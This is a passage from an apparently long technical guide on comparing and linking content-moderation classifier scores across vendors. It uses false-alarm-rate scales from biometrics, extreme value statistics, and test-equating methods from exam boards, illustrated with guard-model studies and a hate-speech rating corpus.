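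| Software version | Threshold for 1 in 1,000 | Threshold for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.58 | 11,600 | 13,700 |
| 1.60 to 1.64 | 19 | 40 |
| 2.0.0 and 2.0.1 | 35 | 50 |
| 2.0.2 onward | 30 | 40 |

A customer who kept a threshold of 40 when upgrading from version 1.64 to 2.0.0 would have let through more false matches. If they had recorded their target false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, they could have looked up the new threshold, which was 50.

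### Error rates in the BioAPI standard

BioAPI is an international standard that lets one application use biometric components from several vendors. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric application programming interface* (2018) includes a data type, BioAPI_FMR, for false match rates. In what appears to be a Java version of the interface, each candidate match has a value named "FMRAchieved", according to a contents list from DIN, the German standards body. These names suggest that applications and components exchange error rates instead of raw scores. An application could then request a maximum false match rate, and each vendor's component would find the corresponding threshold on its own scale.

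A moderation API that set thresholds by false-alarm rate would accept an instruction such as "flag at most 1 in 1,000 harmless comments", and a site could change vendors without changing the instruction. The site would still have to check that the new vendor's classifier stays within that rate. The BioAPI standard for biometric software does not cover how well systems perform, so conforming to it is not evidence that a component's reported rates are correct.

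### Building the scale for harm scores

An operator can put any set of classifiers on this scale by running the same harmless texts through each of them. It draws the texts from its own traffic, has people remove any that break its policy, and sorts each classifier's scores from highest to lowest. With 10,000 harmless texts, the 100th-highest score is the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and the 10th-highest is the threshold for 0.1%. The results for two imaginary classifiers might look like this:

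| Share of harmless texts scoring at least this high | Common score (−log₁₀ of the share) | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

To flag content at a common score of 2, the operator sets the threshold at 0.74 for classifier A and 0.09 for classifier B.

The common score depends only on how a classifier ranks texts, so it would stay the same if a vendor squared all its scores. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, because the calculation uses only harmless texts. An operator that uses the highest of thirteen category scores can measure that combined score's false-alarm rate directly on the harmless texts, without guessing how much the categories' false alarms overlap.

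People must label the texts near the top of the list, because the harmful ones are concentrated there. On the earlier site with 10,000 comments a day, 346 comments scored at least 0.8, and 196 of those were harmless, which is 2% of all harmless comments. If the operator skipped labeling and flagged the top 2% of all comments, the threshold would fall at the 200th comment instead of the 346th, and the real false-alarm rate would be well below 2%. Reviewers don't need to label all 10,000 comments, though. They can start at the top and stop once they have counted 196 harmless ones. The comments further down affect only the total number of harmless comments, which the operator can estimate from a small random sample.

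### What the scale leaves out

A common score of 3 means that 1 in 1,000 harmless texts score 3 or higher, not that a flagged text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmless. Aware blurs this distinction when it describes the rate as the likelihood that an accepted match "is actually a false match".

The scale also doesn't show how many harmful texts a classifier misses. Aware says its score doesn't imply any particular rate of missed matches, which depends on the quality of the customer's images. Even random scores could be put on this scale. At the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, they would flag 1% of harmless texts and only 1% of harmful ones.

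Real classifiers with equal false-alarm rates can catch very different shares of unsafe inputs. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) prompted seven general-purpose vision-language models to label inputs safe or unsafe, and averaged each model's scores over 15 wordings of the prompt. At thresholds where each model wrongly flagged exactly 5% of the safe inputs in one benchmark, the models caught between 11% and 33% of the unsafe ones. An operator choosing between such models would need harmful examples as well as safe ones.

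Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Weng and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing the task, the scores for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. A false-alarm rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and an operator that edits the prompt should rerun the harmless texts.

Finally, the false-alarm rate for an item can be higher than the rate for a single check. Searching for one face among 1,000 people gives the system 1,000 chances of a false match, so Aware subtracts the base-10 logarithm of the number of people, which is 3 in this case, from the score. Moderation has the same problem when a guard model rechecks a chatbot's reply after every sentence. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless reply of 20 sentences has a chance of up to 2%. In *When Are Reasoning-Based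 Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the guard model ResponseGuard checked replies this way and interrupted 28.5% of the harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5. An operator that wants a certain rate per reply should build the scale from the highest score each reply receives across all its checks.

### How many harmless texts are enough

The accuracy of an estimated false-alarm rate depends on how many harmless texts in the sample score above the threshold. When the rate is low, even a large sample may contain too few of these texts to give a good estimate.

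| Target false-alarm rate | Texts at or above the threshold, out of 10,000 | 95% interval for the true rate | Sample needed for 30 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.06% | 300,000 |

At a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on ten texts, and the true rate could be half the target or nearly twice it. Two classifiers matched at 0.1% could therefore have true rates that differ by a factor of two or more. At 0.01%, the threshold depends on a single text and is close to useless.

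The last column uses the "rule of thirty" from biometrics. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024) explains that once a test has produced at least 30 errors, the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate with 90% confidence. When a sample has no errors, testers use the "rule of three", which sets the upper limit of the rate at 3 divided by the sample size. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 texts, the upper limit is about 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.

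Vendors' tables can list false accept rates that are too low for their samples to measure reliably. A rate of 1 in 100,000, measured on 200,000 pairs, is based on about two false matches. For its oldest software, Innovatrics lists a threshold for a rate of 1 in a million. At that rate, 200,000 pairs would contain 0.2 false matches on average, so the threshold can't have come from counting false matches.

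Large samples are easier to get in biometrics because testers can compare every person with every other. About 7,750 people make 30 million pairs, though pairs that share a person are not fully independent. A moderation team gets only one test from each harmless text, so it has to collect 30,000 texts to run 30,000 tests. The texts should also come from many users and conversations, because a hundred near-identical posts from one argument provide little more information than one post.

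### Extrapolating to rarer false alarms

The ISO/IEC standard is mainly about estimating false match rates that are too low to measure by counting. It uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the chance of winds or tsunamis larger than any on record. The method fits a curve to the highest scores in the sample and extends it beyond them.

The standard describes two ways of choosing the scores to fit. In the block method, the tester divides the scores into equal blocks, keeps the highest scores from each (typically one to five), and fits a generalized extreme value distribution to them. This family of curves describes the largest values in big samples. Keeping more scores per block provides more data, but keeping too many brings in ordinary scores that distort the fit.

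In the threshold method, the tester chooses a cutoff u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to all the scores above it. For harm scores, the estimated false-alarm rate at a higher threshold t would be

rate(t) = rate(u) × (1 + ξ(t − u) / b)^(−1/ξ)

The tester can count rate(u) directly. The number b sets how far the scores spread above the cutoff u, and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. To choose u, the tester plots the estimated ξ for many possible cutoffs and picks one near the lower end of a range where the estimate is stable.

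Suppose that 2% of harmless texts have log-odds above 1 (a score of 0.73). If b is 1 and ξ is close to 0, the formula becomes 2% × e^(−(t − 1)) and reaches 0.01% at log-odds of 6.3, a score of about 0.998. But if the true ξ is 0.2, the false-alarm rate at that threshold is 0.054%, more than five times the target. Small errors in ξ cause large errors in the estimated rate far out in the tail, so ISO/IEC requires testers to report a confidence interval with every extrapolated rate. Testers must also compare the fitted curve with the observed scores on a quantile plot, where a good fit lies along the diagonal.

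A curve fitted to a sample cannot predict the scores of a kind of text missing from that sample. Identical twins and siblings can produce a small second peak among the highest match scores, and the standard suggests analyzing the groups separately if the peak is large enough to matter. The scores of harmless texts probably have similar peaks. News reports about massacres, song lyrics and posts that quote an insult to complain about it could score far higher than ordinary conversation. An operator could test the extrapolation by fitting the curve to 10,000 texts and comparing its prediction with the count in a sample of 100,000.

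### Saturated scores

The method also needs scores that differ from one another near the threshold. Some classifiers produce scores crowded at 0 and 1, a problem known as saturation. Suppose 5% of harmless texts and 80% of harmful ones score exactly 1. A threshold of 1 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. The operator could reduce the rate to 1% by flagging a random fifth of the texts that score 1, but would then catch only 16% of harmful texts.

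*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found an extreme case in a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The probabilities of its verdict words were at 0 or 1 for 99.8% of inputs. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches, so a model that normally caught 80% of harmful replies would catch about 8%. At its normal setting, this guard was nearly as accurate on replies as ResponseGuard, which doesn't reason first (an average F1 score of 76.6 versus 77.3), so an ordinary accuracy table would not have revealed the problem.

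The paper tested only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, and it doesn't give ResponseGuard's recall at 1%. But the explanation is plausible, since a model that has just written an argument for one verdict will put nearly all the probability on that verdict. Averaging several runs would probably not help much, because only 2.5% of the guard's verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed when it reasoned again from scratch.

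Some saturation comes from rounding. Log-odds of 8 and 12 both become 1.00 when a program rounds the probability to two decimals, so operators who run their own models should save the log-odds. Calibration by isotonic regression can also create ties. In one of the pipelines that Weng and colleagues tested, these ties meant that a threshold could give a false-alarm rate of 2.5% or one above the 5% target, but nothing in between. Without isotonic regression, the same scores could reach 5.0%. Operators should therefore choose false-alarm thresholds from the raw scores.

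### Thresholds on a different kind of content

Weng and colleagues also tested whether a false-alarm rate stays the same on new data. They set thresholds for a 5% rate on the training images of the UnsafeBench benchmark, then applied them unchanged to UnsafeBench's test images and to HoliSafe-Bench, where each input is an image with a question. They did this for a single calibrated prompt and for the calibrated average of all 15 prompts.

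| False-alarm rate | Single prompt | Average of 15 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench test set, mean of seven models | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| HoliSafe-Bench, mean of seven models | 19.5% | 17.4% |
| HoliSafe-Bench, lowest and highest model | 0.6% and 31.2% | 2.6% and 27.0% |

The thresholds worked well on new images from the same benchmark, but produced three to four times as many false alarms as planned on the other benchmark. The variation between models is a bigger problem for a common scale than the average increase. With the 15-prompt average, the smallest and largest of the three Qwen models had almost equal false-alarm rates on the UnsafeBench test set, 5.7% and 5.6%. On HoliSafe-Bench, the small model's rate fell to 2.6% while the large model's rose to 27.0%. An operator who had matched the two on UnsafeBench would see the large model flag about ten times as many safe inputs as the small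 one, and no single correction applied to both could fix that.

Calibrating the scores on the first benchmark didn't prevent this. Uncalibrated scores gave average rates of 16.2% to 17.4% on HoliSafe-Bench, about the same as the calibrated ones. A calibration map that always rises with the score can't change which inputs lie above the corresponding threshold. Calibration changed none of the 127,428 decisions that Weng and colleagues checked for the 15-prompt average.

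The increases may be larger than those an operator would see on a familiar stream, because moving from images alone to images with questions is a bigger change than most sites will see from one month to the next, and because the models were general-purpose rather than dedicated guard models. But a company that extends its comment filter to chatbot prompts is making a similar change. It should set new thresholds using scores from harmless prompts. By the rule of thirty, about 3,000 of these prompts would be enough to estimate a 1% false-alarm rate to within 30%.

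## Linking two scales with the methods of test equating

Linking translates one classifier's scores directly into another's, so it doesn't need people to label texts, as calibration and false-alarm rates do. A site whose Perspective threshold of 0.8 works well could use linking to find the score on a new vendor's scale that flags the same share of comments. The methods come from exam boards, which were using them on the SAT, the US college admissions test, by 1941.

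### Why exam boards equate

Exam boards write a new set of questions, called a form, for each test date, because people who take the test twice might otherwise remember the answers. The forms follow the same specification but differ in difficulty. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, Kolen (1988) imagines two students who compete for a scholarship with scores from different dates. The student with the higher score may just have had the easier form. Equating adjusts the scores for the difference in difficulty, so that a given score means the same on either form.

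Kolen explains why it would be unfair for boards to instead rescale each date's scores to an average of 50. If the August candidates are stronger than the February ones, a student would get a better score by taking the test in February.

Percentile scores for classifiers have the same weakness. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) uses forecasting models whose raw scale shifts at every retraining, so it replaces each score with its percentile among the scores the same model gave on its latest validation data. This is reasonable if the validation periods are similar. But if a publisher calculated percentiles separately for a gardening forum and a politics forum, the top 1% of comments on each would get the same score, although the gardening comments would probably be much milder. A link has to separate how harshly a classifier scores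 from how harmful the texts are, just as equating separates the difficulty of a test form from the ability of the people who took it.

### Texts as examinees

In moderation, the text is the examinee and the classifier is the test form.

| Exams | Moderation |
|---|---|
| Examinee | Text |
| Test form | Classifier |
| Ability | How harmful the text really is |
| An easier form | A classifier that gives the same texts higher scores |
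| An examinee who takes both forms | A text that both classifiers score (an anchor text) |
| An anchor test, which two groups of examinees both take | A third classifier, which scores two sets of texts |

A text scored by two classifiers corresponds to a person who took two exams, not to a question that appears on both, because the text is what the classifiers are measuring. A classifier usually returns just one score per category, so nothing here corresponds to an exam's individual questions.

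*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) applies equating to AI benchmarks, with the AI model as the examinee and the benchmark as the test form, to measure how capable a model is. A test of the classifiers themselves would likewise treat them as examinees. Linking harm scores requires different roles because the aim is to measure the text, so the text is the examinee and the classifier is the test form.

### Three ways to collect the data

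The simplest design is the single group, in which both classifiers score the same texts. Exam boards often can't use it, because it doubles the testing time, and fatigue may lower people's scores on the second form or practice may raise them. Fatigue and practice don't affect a classifier that judges each text separately, and a second score takes only one more API call, so this design should be the default for classifiers. It also shows how closely the two sets of scores agree, which the other designs can't show directly.

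The closest precedent for linking several vendors' scores is the Anchor Test Study of 1972 and 1973, which linked eight major commercial reading tests at the request of the US Congress. According to the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), each student took two of the tests, and the linking phase needed 21 groups of about 5,000 students. Linking eight classifiers would need only one sample of 5,000 texts, because every classifier could score every text.

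In the equivalent-groups design, the operator randomly sends each text to one classifier or the other. Apart from chance, any difference between the two sets of scores is then due to the classifiers. This design suits an operator that can't send every text to both, perhaps because one guard model is slow or a contract forbids sharing a text with two vendors. The split must be random because if, for example, weekday comments went to one vendor and weekend comments to the other, differences between the comments could be mistaken for differences between the classifiers.

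Linking two scales is hardest when the classifiers scored different texts from different sources. When two different groups take different exams, exam boards link the scores with an anchor test that both groups take. Moderators can similarly use a third classifier that scores both sets of texts.

Whether an operator needs this design often depends on what data it has kept. A site that saved its comments with their Perspective scores can still use a single-group design after Perspective has closed, by running the new vendor's classifier on those comments. If the site kept the scores but deleted the comments, it can link those scores only through another classifier that scored the comments at the time. Two companies that can't share user data could each run the same open guard model on their own texts and exchange only the score distributions. They could also use a single-group design by both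 scoring a public set of texts, but the link would be reliable for their own traffic only if the public texts resembled it.

### Mean, linear and equipercentile links

Suppose classifiers A and B score the same texts. A's scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and B's have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A site that flags comments at 0.50 on A wants the corresponding score on B. The three standard methods give different answers:

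| Method | B score corresponding to a score x on A | Result for x = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | x + (μ_B − μ_A) | 0.85 |
| Linear | μ_B + (σ_B / σ_A)(x − μ_A) | 0.75 |
| Equipercentile | G⁻¹(F(x)) | 0.91 |

Here μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. F(x) is the share of texts that score x or lower on A, and G is the same function for B. Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, gives these formulas along with free software for all three methods.

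Mean linking assumes that B scores every text 0.35 higher than A. Linear linking also adjusts for the difference in spread. On A, a score of 0.50 is two standard deviations above the mean, so it corresponds to the score two standard deviations above B's mean, which is 0.55 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.75.

Equipercentile linking matches scores by rank. In this example, 3% of texts score 0.50 or more on A, and 3% score 0.91 or more on B, so 0.50 on A corresponds to 0.91 on B.

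The linear and equipercentile links give different results because the two score distributions have different shapes. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3% of values are at least two standard deviations above the mean, so A's 3% is close to normal. On B, 3% of texts score at least 0.91, which is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. A bell-shaped distribution would have only about 1 value in 6,000 that high. B gives most texts similar scores and a few texts much higher ones, and the linear link misses this long tail because it uses only the mean and standard deviation. If another 4% of texts score between 0.75 and 0.91 on B, a site using the linear link would flag 7% of its comments instead of 3%.

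The two methods give the same results when the score distributions have the same shape. Even for two forms of the same college mathematics test, in Kolen's example, the results are similar in the middle of the score range but differ at the extremes. Moderation thresholds are usually near an extreme, so equipercentile linking is normally the better choice for them.

A linear link can also produce scores outside the range 0 to 1. In this example, 0.95 on A would correspond to 1.05 on B. Linking the log-odds instead of the raw scores prevents this, but the two distributions of log-odds still need to have similar shapes.

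Two classifiers that flag the same share of texts can still make different numbers of errors. The site in the earlier example flagged 346 comments a day, of which 150 were harmful and 196 harmless. If a better classifier flagged the same number, 180 of them might be harmful and 166 harmless. To keep the false-alarm rate the same instead, the operator would compute the equipercentile link from harmless texts only, which requires some of the labeling that a link computed from all texts avoids.

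*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) uses this second approach for models that detect malicious content. After each retraining, the method maps the new model's scores on harmless examples to a fixed scale of false-alarm rates. Other teams can then keep their thresholds, such as blocking at 0.1% and alerting at 1%. The method uses only harmless examples because, according to the paper, attackers change their behavior quickly while harmless content stays comparatively stable.

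### Chained links

When classifiers A and B scored different texts, the operator can link them through a third classifier that scored both sets. For example, if a calm forum uses A, a rowdy forum uses B, and classifier V has scored the comments on both, the operator can link A to V on the calm forum's comments and then link V to B on the rowdy forum's comments.

1. On the calm forum, 3% of comments score 0.50 or more on A, and 3% score 0.70 or more on V. So 0.50 on A corresponds to 0.70 on V.
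2. On the rowdy forum, 8% of comments score 0.70 or more on V, and 8% score 0.91 or more on B. So 0.70 on V corresponds to 0.91 on B.

The chain links 0.50 on A to 0.91 on B. Without V, the operator might have matched the top 3% on one forum with the top 3% on the other, and set B's threshold too high. As a formula, with P for the calm forum, Q for the rowdy one and H for the distribution of V's scores, the link is

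y = G_Q⁻¹(H_Q(H_P⁻¹(F_P(x))))

Chained linking works only if each of the two links would be the same on the other forum. The main alternative, post-stratification, assumes that comments with the same V score have the same distribution of A scores on both forums, and likewise for B. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, concludes from earlier studies that chained links are less biased when the groups differ a lot, while post-stratification has less random error. This favors chained linking when the two forums are quite different.

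The third classifier needs to respond to the same mix of harms as the other two. In Kolen's example, two groups of students would both average 75% on the full test, but each is better at a different type of question. If three-quarters of the anchor questions are of one type, the groups average 72.5% and 77.5% on the anchor and wrongly appear to differ. Similarly, an anchor classifier that mostly detects slurs would make a forum full of slurs look more harmful than a forum full of threats.

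Random error in the third classifier's scores is also a problem. *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) explains that an anchor with a lot of measurement error may not fully adjust for differences between the groups. A rough word filter is therefore a poor anchor, though it may be the only anchor a site with deleted comments has.

### Smoothing

An equipercentile link computed directly from a sample is bumpy, because each point on it depends on the few texts with nearby scores. Presmoothing fits a smooth curve to each classifier's score distribution before linking. The usual log-linear method preserves the mean, the standard deviation and as many further features of the distribution's shape as the user chooses. Postsmoothing computes the link first and then smooths it. Both approaches reduce random error but add some bias.

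Smoothing generally improves the linking of exam scores. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 methods using 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two shorter tests with some questions in common, applied each method to samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates, and compared the results with a link based on all the candidates. Unsmoothed equipercentile linking was consistently less accurate than at least one other method. For large samples from equivalent groups, equipercentile linking with a form of smoothing was the most accurate, though many methods had broadly similar accuracy.

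Smoothing requires more caution with harm scores than with test scores, because a smooth curve can hide saturation and suggest a threshold that isn't possible with the actual scores. Coarse scales cause a similar problem. A link from OpenAI's scores to Azure's severity levels might return 4.6, but Azure reports only whole numbers, so the operator would have to choose 4 or 5 and accept a different share of flagged texts.

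### The standard error of a link

The standard error of a link is how much the linked score would typically vary if the operator repeated the study with new samples of texts. The operator can estimate it by drawing texts at random from the original sample, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, and then recomputing the link. After several hundred rounds of this resampling, the standard deviation of the linked score estimates the standard error.

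Suppose both classifiers score 1,000 texts, and each flags 30 at the linked thresholds. If both flag the same 24 texts, each also flags 6 that the other doesn't, for a total of 12 texts flagged by only one classifier. The difference between the two flag rates then has a standard error of √12 / 1,000, or about 0.35 percentage points. If A's true flag rate is 3%, B's could easily be from 2.3% to 3.7%. If 1% of texts score between 0.88 and 0.94 on B, an error of 0.35 points moves B's threshold by about 0.02.

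With equivalent groups of 1,000 texts each, the standard error would be 0.76 points, because the classifiers would score different samples and their sampling errors would no longer partly cancel. The operator would need about 4,850 texts per classifier to match the precision that the single-group design gets from 1,000. The single-group design's advantage shrinks if the classifiers flag mostly different texts.

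The standard error covers only random error. Kolen distinguishes this from systematic error, which comes from violating a method's assumptions and doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If an operator links two classifiers on English comments and uses the link for German ones, adding more English comments won't remove the systematic error. Both kinds of error tend to accumulate when operators link a long series of classifier versions, each to the one before.

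### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates each examinee's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a person with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))). *Balance of Benchmarks* uses a related model for whole benchmarks, fitting a rising curve of expected scores to each one. A version for harm scores could be

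expected score of classifier i = Φ(a_i(θ − b_i))

where θ is how harmful the text is and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The number b_i is the level of harm at which the classifier's expected score reaches 0.5, and a_i sets how steeply the curve rises there. Once the operator has fitted these curves, it can convert a score on one classifier to a value of θ, and then to the expected score on any other.

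This could help an operator with many classifiers, because not every classifier has to score every text. If the operator fits the classifiers in separate batches, it must also put the batches on one scale. *An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) covers this step in detail.

Item response theory (IRT) suits exams better than classifiers. An exam has dozens of questions for estimating a person's ability, while a text may have only two or three harm scores. Common IRT models also assume that a single quantity, θ, explains all the scores, so if rudeness and hatred vary separately, θ will blend the two. Guard models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, which would affect θ as if they were real differences in harm. For two classifiers, equipercentile linking is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

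### What equating requires

All these methods produce a conversion table for any two sets of scores, even random numbers. Whether the converted scores can replace the originals depends on the instruments. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, was already warning against the belief that statistical methods can make all tests comparable. Equating is the strictest kind of linking, and researchers generally list five requirements for it:

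- **Same construct.** Both instruments measure the same property.
- **Equal reliability.** Both measure it with the same precision.
- **Symmetry.** Converting a score from A to B and back returns the original score.
- **Equity.** It makes no difference to the person tested which instrument is used.
- **Population invariance.** The link is the same in every subgroup.

Moses adds that the measurement conditions must be the same. For example, a classifier that receives a whole conversation works under different conditions from one that receives only the last message.

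Symmetry rules out ordinary regression, which is probably the first method many engineers would try. Suppose the scores of A and B in the example have a correlation of 0.8. Regression predicts a B score of 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.71 for a text that scores 0.50 on A. In the other direction, it predicts an A score of 0.39 from a B score of 0.71, not the original 0.50. Regression gives the best prediction for an individual text, but its predictions are less spread out than real scores. A site that used 0.71 as its threshold on B would flag more texts than one that used 0.75, the value from the linear link.

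People can exploit unequal reliability. The National Research Council repeats the old testing advice that a candidate who expects to fail should choose the less reliable form, because it offers a better chance of an undeservedly high score. Someone posting abuse should likewise prefer the noisier classifier, which is more likely to give the post an undeservedly low score. No conversion table can fix this, because rescaling a noisy score doesn't remove the noise. Without equal reliability, equity fails, since it matters to the abuser which classifier a site uses. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* nevertheless calls equal reliability "more of a convenience than a requirement".

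Population invariance is the easiest requirement to check with data. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) note that equating functions are by definition supposed to be the same across subgroups, and propose two measures of how far a link departs from this.

### The weaker grades of linking

Researchers have several names for links that fall short of equating. Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, distinguishes five types of linking, and later frameworks arrange them somewhat differently. These four grades are the most useful for classifiers:

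| Grade | What it links | What the result supports | Possible example in moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Forms built to one specification, with equal reliability | Using the scores interchangeably | Two copies of a model whose scores differ only in scale |
| Concordance | Similar but not identical tests | Comparing scores within the group studied | Two vendors' hate scores on one site's comments |
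| Projection | Any two tests taken by the same people | A one-way prediction | Azure's severity predicted from OpenAI's confidence |
| Moderation | Different tests taken by different groups | Very general comparisons | Reviewers choosing a threshold on each classifier to fit one written rule |

Moderation, the last grade, can be statistical, matching score distributions, or social, relying on people's judgment, as in the table's example. It is unrelated to content moderation.

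The National Research Council calls another grade of linking "calibration". It applies to tests that share a framework but differ in length or reliability, such as a short screening test and the full version. A small guard model and a larger one trained for the same policy would fit this description. Calibration in this sense doesn't involve probabilities of harm. Moses avoids the term because testing experts use it in several ways.

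### Which grade two vendors can reach

Scores from two vendors' classifiers can be linked by concordance at best. The vendors define harm differently, train on different data and make different mistakes, so their classifiers almost certainly don't meet the requirements of equal constructs and equal reliability. Population invariance is doubtful too. The thresholds that Weng and colleagues set on one benchmark gave about three to four times the false-alarm rate on another, and a link between two classifiers would stay accurate after such a change of benchmark only if the change affected both classifiers equally. Any-guardrail promises that developers can swap classifiers without changing their code. This holds for the software, but it would hold for decisions based on the scores only if the scores were equated.

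Concordance itself requires fairly close agreement. A common rule in testing is that two tests should have a correlation of at least 0.866, the point at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty in predicting the other:

reduction in uncertainty = 1 − √(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 40%. For harm scores, an operator should also check how many comments both classifiers flag. Most comments are clearly harmless, and agreement on those can produce a high correlation even when the classifiers disagree about comments near the threshold.

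When Virginia changed test publishers in 1997, it faced much the same problem as a site that changes vendors. It linked the old and new tests only in subjects where their content was similar enough. In eighth-grade mathematics, the correlation between the two tests was 0.81 in a sample of 596 students, slightly below the usual standard. The National Research Council reports that predictions from the old scores matched the new results well for the state as a whole, but varied substantially across districts.

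A concordance between two classifiers could likewise keep the total number of flagged comments steady after a change of vendor, while the site flags many more comments on some boards and many fewer on others. That may be good enough for a site that needs a starting threshold, but not for converting a user's old scores to the new scale and suspending the user based on the result.

Some pairs of classifiers don't qualify even for concordance. Matching percentiles between OpenAI's scores and Azure's, for example, would treat a measure of confidence as equivalent to a measure of severity. An operator can still predict one score from the other if both classifiers have scored the same texts, but the prediction works in only one direction and may not hold on other content. For a shared policy, the operator would do better to have reviewers read examples at each Azure level and in each range of OpenAI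 scores, and choose the two thresholds directly.

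## Choosing and maintaining anchor texts

An operator can compute a link from any texts that two classifiers have both scored, but the link won't work on live traffic if these anchor texts are poorly chosen. They should range from harmless to extreme, because the link can't be determined at scores where there are no texts, and more of them should fall near the threshold the operator plans to use than elsewhere. A random sample may supply too few texts there, since a threshold that flags 3% of 1,000 comments depends on about 30 of them.

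The operator can fix this by oversampling high-scoring comments and weighting the sample afterward, as when collecting labels for calibration. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, sampled hate speech similarly. They estimate that less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so they sorted comments with rough preliminary models and took far more from the hateful end, while giving every comment some chance of selection. Searching for slurs, though easier, would have produced anchors that all contain the same few words.

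The anchors should also match the site's mix of harm categories and languages. Since Perspective scores German higher than English, a bilingual publisher needs anchors in both languages and probably a separate link for each. Length matters too, because Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, according to Hartmann and colleagues. An insult at the end of a long comment would therefore affect the new classifier's score but not Perspective's.

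Anchor texts used only to link two classifiers don't need human ratings. But if both classifiers score news reports about massacres too high, the link won't reveal the shared error. Anchors that people have rated for severity can reveal it. They also let an operator place a new classifier on the scale years later without access to the old one, but they require many ratings.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

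The fullest example of measured anchors comes from Kennedy's group at the University of California, Berkeley. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting set of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, which 11,143 people rated. The scale runs from supportive speech through neutral speech and hostility to calls for genocide.

The raters answered ten questions about each comment, most of which had five possible answers. Kennedy and colleagues then estimated each question's difficulty, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before raters tend to choose answers that indicate more hate.

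| Item | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 |
| Disrespect | −2.26 |
| Attacking or defending a group | −1.10 |
| Insult | −0.94 |
| Calling a group inferior or superior | −0.51 |
| Dehumanization | 0.61 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 |
| Hate speech (overall judgment) | 0.86 |
| Violence | 2.22 |
| Genocide | 3.11 |

They used a faceted Rasch model, which extends the Rasch model for exams by adding a term for the person who does the marking:

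log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that a rater gives answer k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder answer. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is the difficulty of the item, and α is the strictness of the rater. τ_k is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer k. Like a strict exam marker, a strict rater gives lower marks and so finds fewer comments hateful.

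Suppose a comment has a θ of 1 and, for simplicity, the items are yes-or-no questions with τ = 0. A rater with α = 0 has a 60% chance of calling the comment dehumanizing, because the log-odds are 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. A stricter rater with α = 1 has a 35% chance of doing so. The first rater has only an 11% chance of saying that the comment calls for genocide.

The model can separate θ from α only if the raters' work overlaps. Otherwise, low ratings on a batch of comments could mean either that the comments were mild or that the raters were strict. The Berkeley team therefore gave each ordinary comment to four raters. Six of the 26 comments in each rater's batch came from a reference set of 70, which the team had chosen to illustrate seven levels of the scale. This connected all the raters and comments in one network.

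Raters often disagreed, with agreement on every item below 0.5 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model still works when raters disagree, as long as each rater is consistently strict or lenient. Sachdeva and colleagues removed raters whose answers were too erratic or too uniform, who finished too quickly, or who failed other checks, leaving 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments. The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94, meaning that about 94% of their variation reflects differences between comments and the rest is error.

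The scale has limits as a set of anchors. All the raters lived in the United States and over 80% were White, so the scale reflects their average judgment, which may not match that of other populations. It also separates some levels poorly. The reference comments for violence and for genocide had similar average scores, as did those for hostility and dehumanization.

It is a weak anchor for general toxicity scores too. Kennedy and colleagues found that their hate scores correlated at 0.66 with Perspective's toxicity score and only 0.42 with its identity attack score, although identity attack sounds closer to hate speech. Knowing the toxicity score therefore reduces the uncertainty about the hate score by 24%, compared with the 50% that test makers usually want for a concordance. The correlations may be low partly because the scale distinguishes supportive comments from neutral ones, which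 Perspective wasn't designed to do.

### Language models on the human scale

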